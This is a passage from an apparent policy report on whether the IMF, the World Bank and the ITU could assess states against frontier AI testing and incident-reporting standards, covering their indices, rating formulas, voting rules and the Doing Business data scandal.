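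The climate precedent has also become less useful. In April 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of mission creep, saying it spent too much time on climate, gender and social issues. The Bretton Woods Committee links the 2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review to criticism from the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, and lists AI among the emerging policy areas in the debate about priorities.

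That review is the natural place to decide how far the IMF should go. In outlining its *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, the IMF promised priorities for the next five to ten years and a framework for deciding when to engage in new policy areas. In April the Fund's steering committee said it looked forward to the final version and asked for closer surveillance of systemic risks from AI, non-bank finance and digital assets (IMF 2026). By October the Board had approved a package of policy reviews that included surveillance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجدعان*, an Arabic account of the committee's next statement. So the members want surveillance to cover AI, but as a source of economic and financial risk. Checking testing laws would have to compete with debt and inflation for staff time, under a framework partly designed to limit how much attention new subjects receive.

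### The AI Preparedness Index

The IMF does already give countries a score for AI. Its AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies, and its staff introduced it in a 2024 study of AI and employment. The index has four dimensions with equal weight:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet access and its cost, secure servers, conditions for online trade |
| Human capital and labour-market policies | Schooling, science graduates, digital skills, social protection |
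| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, credit for businesses, openness to trade and capital |
| Regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business, and how effective the government is |

The staff collect no new evidence for it. They take published indicators from the World Bank, the World Economic Forum, the International Labour Organization, several UN bodies and the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. Because the indicators have different units, they first convert each to a scale from 0 to 1:

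rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then average the indicators within each dimension, and average the four dimensions. A country that scores 0.9 on infrastructure, 0.7 on human capital, 0.7 on innovation and 0.5 on regulation has an index of 0.7. Raising its regulation score to 0.9, an enormous reform, would raise the index only to 0.8. A country can therefore make up for poor regulation with fast internet and good universities. That is reasonable for seeing who might profit from AI, but in a safety standard, one missing legal power can make all the others ineffective.

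Despite its name, the regulation and ethics dimension doesn't measure rules about AI. One indicator comes from a World Economic Forum survey that asked business executives how fast their country's law was adapting to digital business models, such as online shopping and financial technology. Another is the World Bank's estimate of government effectiveness, which combines many sources on the quality of public services and the civil service. Neither indicator shows whether any official can require a test of a frontier model. A strict testing law might even lower a country's score if executives thought it made the legal system slower to adapt.

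In the 2023 data, Singapore scored highest, at about 0.80, followed by Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77. China scored about 0.64. Denmark has no frontier developer, and the United States has no federal law that requires testing, so their nearly equal scores don't show how either would fare on the sample requirement.

The index is a thin assessment of readiness, since economists can compile it in Washington without speaking to anyone in the countries concerned. Compiling it has not even given the Fund contacts in the ministries that deal with AI. Its main use to a future assessor would be to help identify states that need technical assistance before grading them.

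### The narrower route through finance

If the IMF is clearly justified in assessing AI only where it affects the financial system, it might start with a standard written to address those effects. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the most likely author. Its members are the financial authorities of 24 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, and it is already part of the arrangements that connect standard setters with the IMF.

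In June 2026 the FSB published a consultation report with 12 sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. It released the public's responses in August. As of 12 October, its latest publications did not include the final text, so any account of how the practices might become part of an assessment is provisional.

The concerns of Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, extend beyond banks' use of AI. In August he warned of the risks from frontier models and of a possible disorderly fall in markets in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He wrote to the same officials again in October, when the FSB set out its work on AI and on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Business Standard reports that he also told bankers that month that he had grown more optimistic about countries aligning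 their testing standards for AI. Finance officials evidently see that a bank's safety depends partly on the AI developer's tests.

The easiest way to bring the practices into an FSAP is through a technical note, in which assessors describe how a country's supervisors deal with AI and recommend improvements. Such a note needs no new standard, and its subject can be narrow, as in the Austrian note on smaller banks. Assessors could also use the practices to interpret the existing Basel principles. The principle on operational risk, for instance, already requires supervisors to check that banks can withstand failures of their systems and suppliers. If a supervisor did not know which banks relied on the same AI model, an assessor could treat this as a weakness under that principle and lower the grade.

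Before assessors could grade the practices themselves, somebody would have to turn them into essential criteria, with a method for telling a minor shortcoming from a serious one. The IMF and World Bank boards would then have to accept AI in finance as part of an existing policy area or as a new one. The label "sound practices" also suggests advice for institutions to adapt to their circumstances, and an assessor can't fairly fail a country for departing from advice.

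The FSB could also review its own members first. It regularly publishes peer reviews, including one in October 2026 on how governments provide emergency funding when a large bank fails. A peer review on AI could show which practices are clear enough to assess before the IMF assessed other countries against them.

An FSAP of this kind would leave out frontier AI risks outside the financial sector. If a bank uses a frontier model to detect fraud, its supervisor can make the bank test the model on its own transactions, keep a backup and report failures. But the supervisor usually has no power over the developer, and the bank's tests would not show whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. An unreleased model has no bank customers, so the supervisor would not see an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face unless the attack reached a bank.

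The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European financial authorities inspect technology suppliers that they have designated as critical to finance. If they designated a frontier developer, an FSAP team could examine how the authorities used this power. But that review would focus on whether the service was reliable, which does not establish whether the model is safe.

The finance route also works best in the countries that need it least. Large banking centres have supervisors who can understand a technical report, and they must undergo regular assessments under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). Many states that use AI but don't develop it have small banking systems and seldom volunteer for an assessment. The Fund's training and technical advice, on which it spent $400 million in the 2026 financial year, would probably help these states more than an assessment would.

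### Borrowers and everyone else

The IMF's reputation for power comes from its loans, which it pays in instalments, usually checking before each one whether the government has met agreed conditions. WAM reports that in the 2026 financial year, the Fund's financing totalled $40 billion for 18 countries. The Fund completed more than seven times that number of consultations and related exercises that year, so most of the countries it advised were not receiving new money.

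The IMF could not easily make an AI standard a loan condition, even for those 18. Its guidelines allow a condition only if it is critical to the goals of the economic programme or to a few specific duties under the Articles. A government rescuing its banks might have to strengthen its bank supervisor, which could include improving defences against cyberattacks. But it would be hard to argue that the country needed the power to test frontier models in order to repay the IMF.

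The main AI powers do not need IMF loans. The United States borrows in its own currency, which the rest of the world holds as a reserve. China has the world's largest foreign-exchange reserves and last took an IMF loan in the 1980s. Host states such as the United Arab Emirates are also creditors rather than borrowers. Any AI conditions the Fund attached to its loans would therefore apply only to borrowing countries, most of which have no frontier model to test.

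The IMF has to rely on persuasion and publicity with countries that don't borrow from it, unless they break a binding duty, as Argentina did. Argentina had repaid the Fund in full in 2006, but Article VIII still obliged it to supply accurate data, and its official inflation figures were widely disbelieved. In 2013 the Board censured it, the first censure of any member. Argentina introduced a new price index the next year, and the Board lifted the censure in 2016, after a change of government. So the Fund can put real pressure on a country without a loan, although resolving this case took more than three years and probably an election. The pressure rested on a treaty obligation and on a figure that outsiders could check against shop prices, and an AI assessment would have neither at the start.

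Mühleisen (2026) argues in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that the Fund has the right tools for surveillance and should make its advice more widely heard. This may be true of public debt, where investors have money at stake. A widely publicized report on AI testing would still need readers with some reason to act on it.

### Who could block an assessment

Members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, the sums they subscribe to the Fund, which roughly follow the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, Japan and China about 6 percent each, and Germany a little over 5. The most important decisions need 85 percent of the total, so the United States can block them alone. China would need partners with about another 9 percent to do the same.

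The 85 percent rule covers quota changes and amendments to the Articles, and amendments also need the consent of three-fifths of members. A treaty duty to undergo AI assessments would therefore require American approval. Even with that approval, the process would be slow. Governors approved a quota increase in December 2023, and in October 2026 the steering committee was still urging members to complete their domestic approvals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

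A simple majority would presumably be enough to endorse a new standard for voluntary assessments, as it was for the Basel principles, so other members could outvote the United States. But the Board prefers consensus and seldom adopts a decision that its largest shareholder opposes, and the United States could decline to be assessed even if it lost the vote.

### Bangkok, October 2026

At the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described a modest role for it in AI. Business Standard reports that she favoured self-regulation by the industry with input from the main AI countries, because she thought governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing technology. She said the IMF should take part in its areas of competence, such as productivity, labour markets and risks to financial stability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of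 Anthropic, went further on the same panel. He called for "common sense standards" and said that testing and disclosure should not be completely voluntary.

Georgieva was cautious about the Fund's role even though she warned that, without safeguards, the risks of AI could exceed the opportunities. She runs an institution that has to stay within its mandate and keep its largest member, the United States, on board. During the same week, US Treasury undersecretary Erin Browne complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to positive shocks such as AI. The Fund had just warned that an end to the AI investment boom could hurt growth and financial stability. A critical report on American AI law would draw a stronger objection than this economic forecast did.

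Much of the public argument was about what to call the technology. The Trump administration wanted the steering committee's statement to say "super intelligence". The committee settled on "advanced intelligence technologies", and the final text did not mention artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. The committee's April statement had used the term "artificial intelligence".

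Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, thinks the compromise is more significant. In Arab News' *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*, he counts five uses of the new term and argues that each prepares the way for regulation. The passage on the Fund's own work gives his argument little support. The committee welcomed the IMF's research on the economic effects of these technologies and asked for more analysis and advice within the institution's mandate, but it gave the staff no new authority over AI rules. The statement's most concrete support for safeguards was for the "Bangkok Blueprint", a plan for safer digital finance, stronger cyber defences and cooperation against online fraud, all of which the Fund could take up under its present rules.

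The members could still agree on a text. All of them accepted the statement even though nearly half of the delegates walked out while Russia's finance minister was speaking, according to The Business Times' *Global economy resilient but ‘no room for complacency’, IMF committee head says*. In the same report, Georgieva said many lower-income members feared being left out of the AI industry and falling further behind. A government with that fear is more likely to ask the IMF for help with electricity, skills and investment than for an inspection of its testing laws.

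## The World Bank: country ratings and lending

A poor grade on the Basel principles carries no financial penalty, but the World Bank rates its poorest members every year and uses the ratings to decide how much money each can have. The money comes from the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026), 78 countries are eligible, and IDA's current funding round, which runs to June 2028, is worth $100 billion. A formula distributes about $58 billion of this, and the rating is the most important term in the formula.

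### From rating to allocation

The rating is called the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment (CPIA). The World Bank's *CPIA Criteria 2024* (2024) sets out 16 criteria in four clusters, covering subjects from exchange-rate policy to corruption. Staff rate each criterion from 1 (very weak) to 6 (very strong), in half-point steps. They must rate policies as the government applies them and disregard promises. An assessor would want to judge a law on AI testing the same way.

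The Bank's economists for each country propose the ratings and write down their reasons. According to Prasad's *Country Policy and Institutional Assessment (CPIA)* (2025), specialists elsewhere in the Bank then review them, and a central department settles the disputes that remain after two rounds, usually less than 1 percent of cases. The government can supply facts the staff have missed, but under the manual, these talks are "consultations and not … negotiations". The Bank publishes the numbers for IDA countries and keeps the written reasons confidential.

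The World Bank's country ratings are much closer to a compliance assessment than the IMF's AI index, because people who know each country judge it against published criteria. However, the Bank wrote those criteria. To act as a conduit for frontier AI standards, it would have to add another body's standard to them.

The International Development Association's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) gives the current formula. It has two steps:

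performance rating = 0.24 × (average of clusters A to C) + 0.68 × (cluster D) + 0.08 × (portfolio rating)

allocation is proportional to (performance rating)³ × population × (income per person)^−0.125

Cluster D covers public administration and other government institutions. The portfolio rating reflects how many of the country's IDA projects are in trouble. The formula allocates money in proportion to population, while income has a weak effect. All else equal, a country twice as rich as another gets only about 8 percent less. The performance rating has a strong effect because it is cubed. Every country also receives a base amount of about $20 million a year.

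### What half a point is worth

Suppose an invented country has a 3 on every criterion and on its portfolio, and receives $200 million a year through the formula on top of the base amount. It then improves by half a point on one criterion, while other countries' ratings stay the same:

| Cluster | Criteria in it | Gain from half a point on one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A. Economic management | Monetary and exchange-rate policy, fiscal policy, debt | 1.3 percent, or $2.7 million a year |
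| B. Structural policies | Trade, financial sector, business regulation | 1.3 percent, or $2.7 million |
| C. Social inclusion | Gender equality, fairness of public spending, health and education, social protection and labour, environment | 0.8 percent, or $1.6 million |
| D. Public sector | Property rights and legal rules, budgeting, tax collection, public administration, transparency and corruption | 7 percent, or $13.9 million |

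An increase of half a point on one of cluster D's five criteria raises the cluster average by 0.1. The performance rating rises by 0.68 × 0.1, from 3 to 3.068, and (3.068 ÷ 3)³ is about 1.07.

An AI criterion could therefore have a large effect on a country's allocation or almost none, depending on where the Bank put it. Suppose the Bank added the sample requirement to cluster D as a sixth criterion, and the invented country, which has no AI authority, scored 1. Its cluster average would fall from 3 to 2.67, which would cut its allocation by 21 percent, or $42 million a year. In cluster B, the same score would cost it about $8 million. If the Bank instead made AI one quarter of the existing criterion on business regulation, the country would need to improve by two points on AI to gain $2.7 million.

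A finance minister would notice a loss of $42 million. But because the total to be allocated is fixed, most of the losses would cancel out if nearly every recipient scored 1. The few countries with an AI office would gain at the expense of the rest, and money for clinics and roads would move according to a test that has little to do with poverty. Like IMF loan conditions, the criterion would not reach the companies that build frontier models.

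An AI score would also have side effects. According to Prasad, the ratings also help determine how much debt the Bank thinks a country can carry, and an AI score would not help estimate that. Other development banks might adopt the change as well. The Asian Development Bank, for example, uses the same 16 criteria in its own allocations.

The effect would also be stronger in some countries than in others. IDA caps the share of some large recipients, so a better rating may bring them no extra money, while very small states depend mostly on the base amount. IDA's members have also weakened the link between ratings and money. The performance rating had an exponent of 5 from mid-2008 to mid-2014, when the same half-point in cluster D would have been worth about 12 percent. Members cut the exponent to 4 and then to 3 to send more money to the poorest countries.

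The Bank is reviewing the CPIA. Its Independent Evaluation Group reported in January 2026 that the review may update the criteria to reflect "emerging development and corporate priorities". The Bank could use the review to add AI to the criteria, although the evaluators do not mention this possibility.

### Paying for particular reforms

IDA has another incentive that would suit an AI standard better. Each year it agrees on a few specific reforms with countries whose debts are a concern, such as publishing fuller debt reports. Until 2025, it held back 10 or 20 percent of a country's formula allocation if the government failed to carry them out. It now pays a 10 percent bonus if the government does carry them out, which for the invented country is about $20 million a year.

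An AI version could ask a government to appoint and fund, by a set date, an office that receives warnings about serious incidents. Staff could check this easily, and a country that uses AI but doesn't develop it would get something it needs. The debt programme suggests that the money influences governments but isn't always enough to secure reforms on time. In the 2025 financial year, 61 countries had agreed to reforms, and IDA held back about $600 million from 18 of them, including some that completed their reforms late.

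Debt reform clearly merits this money, because a country in a debt crisis has trouble using any aid well. The Bank would have to make a comparable argument for AI incident offices, and supporters of other good causes would then ask for bonuses too.

### Donors and other countries outside the formula

The Bank's original lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), has 189 members, including the United States and China. Its membership is nearly as universal as the IMF's, but the formula applies to fewer than half of those members.

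The United States and China give money to IDA and receive none. The Center for Global Development's *The ABCs of the IFIs* reports that China has become IDA's fifth-largest donor, and that the Trump administration cut the American pledge for the current round from $4 billion to $3.2 billion. Donors help negotiate the policies attached to each round. A club that included the largest donors could therefore press for an AI criterion that would never apply to its members.

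China may still borrow from the IBRD on terms closer to the market's, but these loans are tiny compared with its economy. The Bank rates selected IBRD countries every three years. It keeps the scores secret and doesn't discuss them with the governments, so a bad score doesn't harm a country's reputation. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and most other rich countries do not borrow from the Bank.

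### What the Articles of Agreement allow

Under its founding treaty, the IBRD exists to help its members rebuild and develop, mainly by financing productive investment. Article IV, section 10, forbids the Bank and its officers to interfere in a member's political affairs or to let a member's political character influence their decisions. They may consider only economic factors. IDA's articles contain a similar ban.

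The World Bank has interpreted "economic" broadly. It once treated corruption as a political matter, but came to accept that corruption diverts money from services such as schools, and in 1998 it expanded the CPIA to cover governance and social policy. In each case, the economic justification was that the policy affected growth, poverty or the use of aid, and the Bank still defines the quality of a country's policies in those terms.

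A rule on frontier AI could meet this test if it protected something the Bank cares about, such as a payment system or a benefits register. A duty to check whether models can help with biological weapons would fit this test as poorly as it fits the IMF's stability test, because it would do little to make a loan to a country like Malawi more productive.

A club's standard could also bring the Bank close to breaking the political ban. If the standard counted models from outside the club as untested, and the Bank required borrowers to use tested models, borrowers would have to buy from the club's companies. If the club consisted of the United States and its allies, China could fairly say that the Bank was taking sides between two of its shareholders.

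### Safeguards inside a loan

The Bank has far more freedom to attach conditions to the projects it finances. It already requires environmental and social safeguards in them, and under the current IDA round it has promised to support 50 countries with broadband or digital platforms for public services.

If a government borrows to build an AI system that screens applications for welfare payments, the Bank could require it to test the system on local data before launch and to report serious errors within a fixed time. It could also ask for a trained team that can overrule the system or switch it off. These conditions resemble all three parts of the sample requirement on a small scale. They fit the Bank's existing mandate because a system that wrongly refuses payments defeats the purpose of the loan.

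They would apply to the government as a customer, though. Like a bank supervisor, the team would usually have no power over the model's developer.

The Bank could go further by making a loan for policy reforms conditional on a national law on incident reporting. It pays out such a loan once its board has approved it and the loan has taken effect, so a government that later stops enforcing the law keeps the money. Conditions on a project last longer because the Bank pays for the work over several years.

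### What the Bank has published on AI rules

The Bank's main study of AI regulation, *Global Trends in AI Governance* (Appaya and Ng, 2024), is a survey that sorts the available methods into industry self-governance, soft law (such as principles and technical standards), binding law, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each method. Binding law, for instance, gives clear and enforceable rules but may become outdated and is expensive to apply. The report illustrates these methods with national examples but doesn't grade any country. Its disclaimer describes it as an overview of emerging practices.

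The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, gives governments more direct advice. Its chapter on regulation warns that without the capacity to enforce them, rules may "govern on paper without providing safeguards in practice". An assessor would need to make that distinction. But according to the same chapter, no single approach to AI governance is best. This is sensible advice for countries with very different legal systems, but it leaves the Bank without its own benchmark for grading them.

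Most of the report is about using AI. Its central message, according to the World Bank's summary, is that developing countries can benefit from AI without building giant all-purpose models, provided they adapt it to local needs. Staff who work on this learn a lot about procurement and public services, but little about whether a frontier developer has tested a model properly.

Hiring people who can judge that would be difficult. According to the Bank's survey, as cited in Business Monthly's *AI Governance Frameworks Driving Innovation, Ethics, And Global Economic Growth* (2026), only 0.7 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to work for government. Such experts would also have little time for each country under the CPIA. At the workshop where Prasad presented the method, Rommel Rabanal of the Asian Development Bank counted 42 separate items, including sub-questions, and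 described a trade-off between breadth and depth.

Rabanal also pointed out a risk of circular evidence. Raters consult the Worldwide Governance Indicators, country scores that the Bank compiles, and those indicators use the ratings as a source. The evidence for an AI criterion could easily become circular too if staff relied on published AI indices, some of which already include the Bank's governance scores.

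### Doing Business

The Bank once ran a public ranking that covered its powerful members too. *Doing Business*, launched in 2003 and eventually covering 190 economies, measured how easy a country's rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. For example, researchers asked local lawyers and accountants how many days it took to register a firm and what the fees were. No loan depended directly on the ranking, but governments cared a lot about it. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to get Russia to 20th place by 2018.

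In 2020 the Bank suspended the ranking after staff reported irregularities. The Bank's review found improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Its board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose report, published in September 2021, is the fullest account of the irregularities.

According to WilmerHale, China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition while the Bank was asking its shareholders, including China, for more capital. The firm reported that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, put pressure on the team. Staff changed the data on three topics, and China came 78th, the same position as the year before. Georgieva, who had since become head of the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's Executive Board reviewed the matter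 and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The Bank ended *Doing Business* that month. Staff had used it as evidence for the CPIA, so they had to compile a list of more than 60 other indicators to help them rate business regulation.

The World Bank's *Policy Indicators Group* presents Business Ready, or B-READY, as an improved replacement. It scores a country separately on its regulations, its public services for companies and how efficiently the two work in practice, and it has no single headline ranking for a government to climb. The Bank's *General Methodology* links to the full handbook and questionnaire. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies. The Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covered 101, and a wider edition is planned for 2026.

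In the first edition, countries averaged 65.5 percent for their regulations but only 49.7 percent for public services, according to ThePrint. An AI assessment might well show a similar gap between the laws governments pass and the offices they set up to apply them.

### Rating one's own shareholders

Publishing the method makes some kinds of tampering easier to spot, but it would not have removed the motive to tamper in the Chinese case, where the Bank needed something from a country it was rating. Any institution that assesses the United States and China on AI would permanently be in that position, because both would contribute to its budget and vote on its leadership.

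The CPIA's software prevents direct contact between the staff who propose a rating and those who review it. But both groups answer to the same management, and WilmerHale traced the pressure over China to the top of the Bank. An AI assessment would be safer with outside assessors whose grades managers could not change. The Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their *Doing Business* grades, which the AI institution should avoid. A body that trained new AI authorities before grading them would have a similar conflict of interest.

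Publishing the evidence would help most, since outsiders could then work out the grade themselves, but this is harder for AI than for business regulation. Anyone can ask a lawyer in Shanghai how long it takes to register a company. A grade for AI testing would depend partly on confidential files about unreleased models, so few people outside the institution could tell whether someone had altered the grade.

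## The ITU: telecommunication standards and the cybersecurity index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, already writes AI standards and scores countries on their cybersecurity. Its members are 194 states, including the United States and China, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies, according to Business News This Week (2026). It seems a better fit for AI than the IMF or the World Bank, but most of its AI standards concern networks and products, and a country can earn points on its cybersecurity index for passing a law even if nobody enforces it.

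### How the ITU makes a recommendation

The ITU calls its technical standards "recommendations". Committees called study groups draft them, each in a field such as security or multimedia. A government or company proposes a piece of work, and members send in written contributions. Engineers, many employed by network operators and equipment makers, combine these into a draft and revise it until no serious objection remains.

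Approval then follows one of two routes. Most technical texts go out to all members for four weeks of comment, and the ITU approves them if nobody raises a substantive problem. The other route is for texts that could affect policy or regulation, which only states can approve. The ITU consults all the states, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. The states at the group's next meeting can approve the text only if none of them opposes it.

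A recommendation to give governments legal power over AI developers would have to take the second route, so the United States or China could block it by sending one delegate to object. The IMF's rule is much easier to satisfy, since its Board endorsed the revised banking principles by simple majority.

States and companies are free to ignore an approved recommendation unless national law makes it compulsory. Companies adopt many recommendations anyway, such as the H.264 video format that the ITU developed with ISO and IEC, because their products need to work together. Safety tests lack that incentive. Anyone can download nearly all ITU recommendations for free, which gives the ITU a practical advantage over ISO.

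### Why states accept binding rules for radio

The ITU also administers the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds its member states. Governments meet every three or four years to agree which services may use which radio frequencies. Before a country puts a satellite into use, it notifies the ITU of the frequencies and orbit, and negotiates with other countries whose systems might suffer interference. The ITU then enters the frequencies in a master register. Other states must avoid interfering with a registered satellite, and a country that skips the procedure has no right to that protection.

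The ITU can't fine anyone for breaking these rules. States mostly follow them because a government that ignored them would put its own broadcasts, aircraft and satellites at risk. Breaches are easy to notice because the affected country can pick up the unwanted signal and often trace it. When states disagree, a 12-member Radio Regulations Board considers appeals. Its newly elected members include one from the United States and one from China (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026).

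The system works less well when a state wants to cause interference. In 2024 the Board called on Russia to stop disrupting several European countries' satellites, but had no way to make it stop.

Testing before release lacks both features that make the radio rules work. A government that lets a developer skip a test loses nothing immediately, and its companies may reach the market sooner. Other countries can't detect a skipped test the way they can detect a stray signal with an antenna. Any harm may come months later and fall mostly on other countries.

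Incident reporting is closer to radio because governments could make it reciprocal. If one side stopped sending warnings, the other could stop too, and each would lose information it needed. But a long silence might mean only that nothing serious had happened, so neither side could easily tell whether the other was cheating.

The best match is probably a standard for identifying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If websites and networks admitted only agents with recognised credentials, they would shut out agents from any country whose companies ignored the standard. The ITU's security study group is working on identity management for agents. Such a standard could help investigators trace an agent after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. But an agent built to evade detection could use stolen credentials, and even genuine credentials would not prove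 that anyone had tested the underlying model.

A club could create the missing incentive itself by closing its markets to models from states that failed an assessment. States would then comply to keep access to those markets, whether or not the ITU had written the rule.

### What the AI standards cover

The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including some still in development. They cover subjects such as 5G network management, speech quality prediction, image compression and the environmental impact of AI systems. An ITU study group is also working on security threats to AI agents and ways to establish trust in them. The report's topics do not include testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

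ITU recommendation F.781.2 sets out test protocols and the evidence needed for AI software used as a medical device. So the ITU can write testing standards when a product has a defined purpose. For example, a tester can compare a program's readings of X-rays with the diagnoses of good radiologists. Frontier models have no single purpose, and a tester may be looking for dangerous abilities that the developer never intended.

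*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggests that the ITU, ISO and IEC could speed up the work by forming a joint group, partly in response to the problems Roberts and Ziosi found with standardising frontier practice. The group would develop a reference architecture (a description of a system's parts in common terms), a classification of risks, and a framework for tests in a controlled environment. It would be modelled on the ITU's focus groups, which do preparatory work before formal drafting begins and can admit non-members. AI security institutes and developers could therefore contribute without joining the ITU.

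A shared classification of risks would be useful to someone assessing a state, because the sample requirement doesn't name the dangers that tests must cover. But the proposal is about assessing AI systems, and it gives nobody the job of assessing governments. The joint work that the ITU described in March 2026 was more modest, and included a database of more than 800 standards and publications and two papers on detecting deepfakes. Agreement is also becoming harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, described "a much more fragmented world" to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

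### The Global Cybersecurity Index

The ITU comes closest to checking national compliance in its Global Cybersecurity Index, which it first published in 2015. It sends governments a questionnaire of about 80 questions, organised into five groups that it calls pillars:

| Pillar | Examples of what earns points |
|---|---|
| Legal | Laws against cybercrime, rules on data protection and on reporting breaches |
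| Technical | A national team that responds to cyber incidents, adoption of security standards |
| Organisational | A national cybersecurity strategy, an agency responsible for it |
| Capacity development | Public awareness campaigns, professional training, university courses |
| Cooperation | Agreements with other countries, partnerships with companies |

Each government appoints a contact person, who answers the questions and attaches evidence, such as a link to a law. ITU staff check the evidence and can ask for more. If a government does not reply, the staff look for public information and invite the government to correct it. No one visits the country or interviews the agency's staff, as the IMF's assessors did in Switzerland. The advantage is that the ITU can score every country, including those that would refuse a mission.

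Each pillar is worth 20 points, so the maximum is 100. Until the fifth edition, in September 2024, the ITU ranked countries by their totals. It now sorts them into tiers, so small differences in score matter less, although a country just below a boundary still has a reason to seek one more point.

| Tier | Score | Countries in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "role-modelling" | 95 to 100 | 46 |
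| 2, "advancing" | 85 to 95 | 29 |
| 3, "establishing", and 4, "evolving" | 20 to 85, divided at 55 | 105 |
| 5, "building" | 0 to 20 | 14 |

The top tier included the United States, Kenya and Rwanda, while China and Switzerland were one tier below. The average score was 65.7. The ITU found that 139 countries had an active incident-response team, up from 109 in the previous edition, and that legal measures were the strongest pillar for most countries.

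The ITU presents the index as a measure of commitment and counts the laws, offices and programmes a country has, so these results do not mean that Rwanda is harder to hack than Switzerland. The previous edition gave the United States 100 out of 100. It came out in June 2021, a few weeks after a ransomware attack forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast.

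### The sample requirement as a sixth pillar

If the ITU added the sample requirement to the index as a sixth pillar of equal weight, each pillar would be worth 16.7 points. Each of the requirement's three parts would be worth a third of the new pillar's points. The table shows how an invented country with full marks on the other five pillars would score, next to the grade it might get for the requirement under the Basel method.

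| Situation in the country | Index score | Tier | Likely Basel grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no AI law and no AI authority | 83.3 | 3 | Non-compliant |
| Both legal duties exist, but no authority checks them | 94.4 | 2 | Materially non-compliant at best |
| Both duties exist, but the authority's staff can't interpret a test | 100 | 1 | Materially non-compliant |
| Both duties exist, and a competent authority enforces them | 100 | 1 | Compliant |

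The index would give a capable authority and an incapable one the same score, because both of their governments could upload a law and an organisation chart. To tell them apart, ITU staff would need test reports, enforcement files and interviews. Governments would be unlikely to submit confidential files about unreleased models through a questionnaire.

The pillar would still affect countries' scores and tiers. If the ITU gave no credit for state laws, the United States would get no points for AI, and its score would fall from 95 or more to between 79 and 83, which is in the third tier. Credit for California's reporting deadline would add 5.6 points and might lift it to the second tier. China could overtake the United States by earning points for its security assessments of generative AI services.

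A drop of two tiers would embarrass the US government, but the United States would lose no money or market access. The ITU doesn't lend money, and it responds to a low score mainly by offering training. It asks every country the same questions, so a country with no AI industry would lose points for lacking the power to test models it will never host.

### What governments decided in Doha

The ITU would need a mandate from its member states for any formal AI assessment. Member states set its direction at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. Companies and other organisations attend only as observers, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The latest conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's formal decisions, according to CircleID's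 *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026). IT-Online reproduces the list of priorities, which includes promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", supporting AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and helping developing countries build skills. The list mentions neither assessments of states nor frontier models.

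The ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), its first plenipotentiary resolution on AI, was the starting point for Doha. Member states told the ITU to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies", specifically to use AI to make telecommunications more efficient and to build networks that can support AI. The Secretary-General must also share information, cooperate with other bodies and report each year. The resolution gives the ITU no authority to assess a state's AI rules, and it doesn't mention the safety of frontier models.

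The wording agreed in Doha is not yet public. CircleID reports that the ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the last day but restricted access to authorised users. The Final Acts may contain a broader version of the 2022 text. But a new power to assess states would be a large change, and the ITU would probably have mentioned it in its announcement.

Governments already disagree about how much authority the ITU should have. Before the conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit group that promotes an open internet, opposed proposals to make cybersecurity a strategic priority for the ITU or to expand its cybersecurity mandate. It also wanted the ITU's AI studies to stay within its technical remit. It fears a repeat of 2012, when 89 states signed revised telecommunication regulations and 55 others, including the United States, did not, largely because of provisions related to the internet.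 An attempt to regulate AI through the ITU could divide its members in a similar way.

The United States remains closely involved in the ITU. The Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American and won re-election in Doha with 164 of 173 votes. The United States and China both kept their seats on the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences. But Trump rejected "globalist" regulation of AI in the same month, so American support for an ITU assessment seems unlikely.

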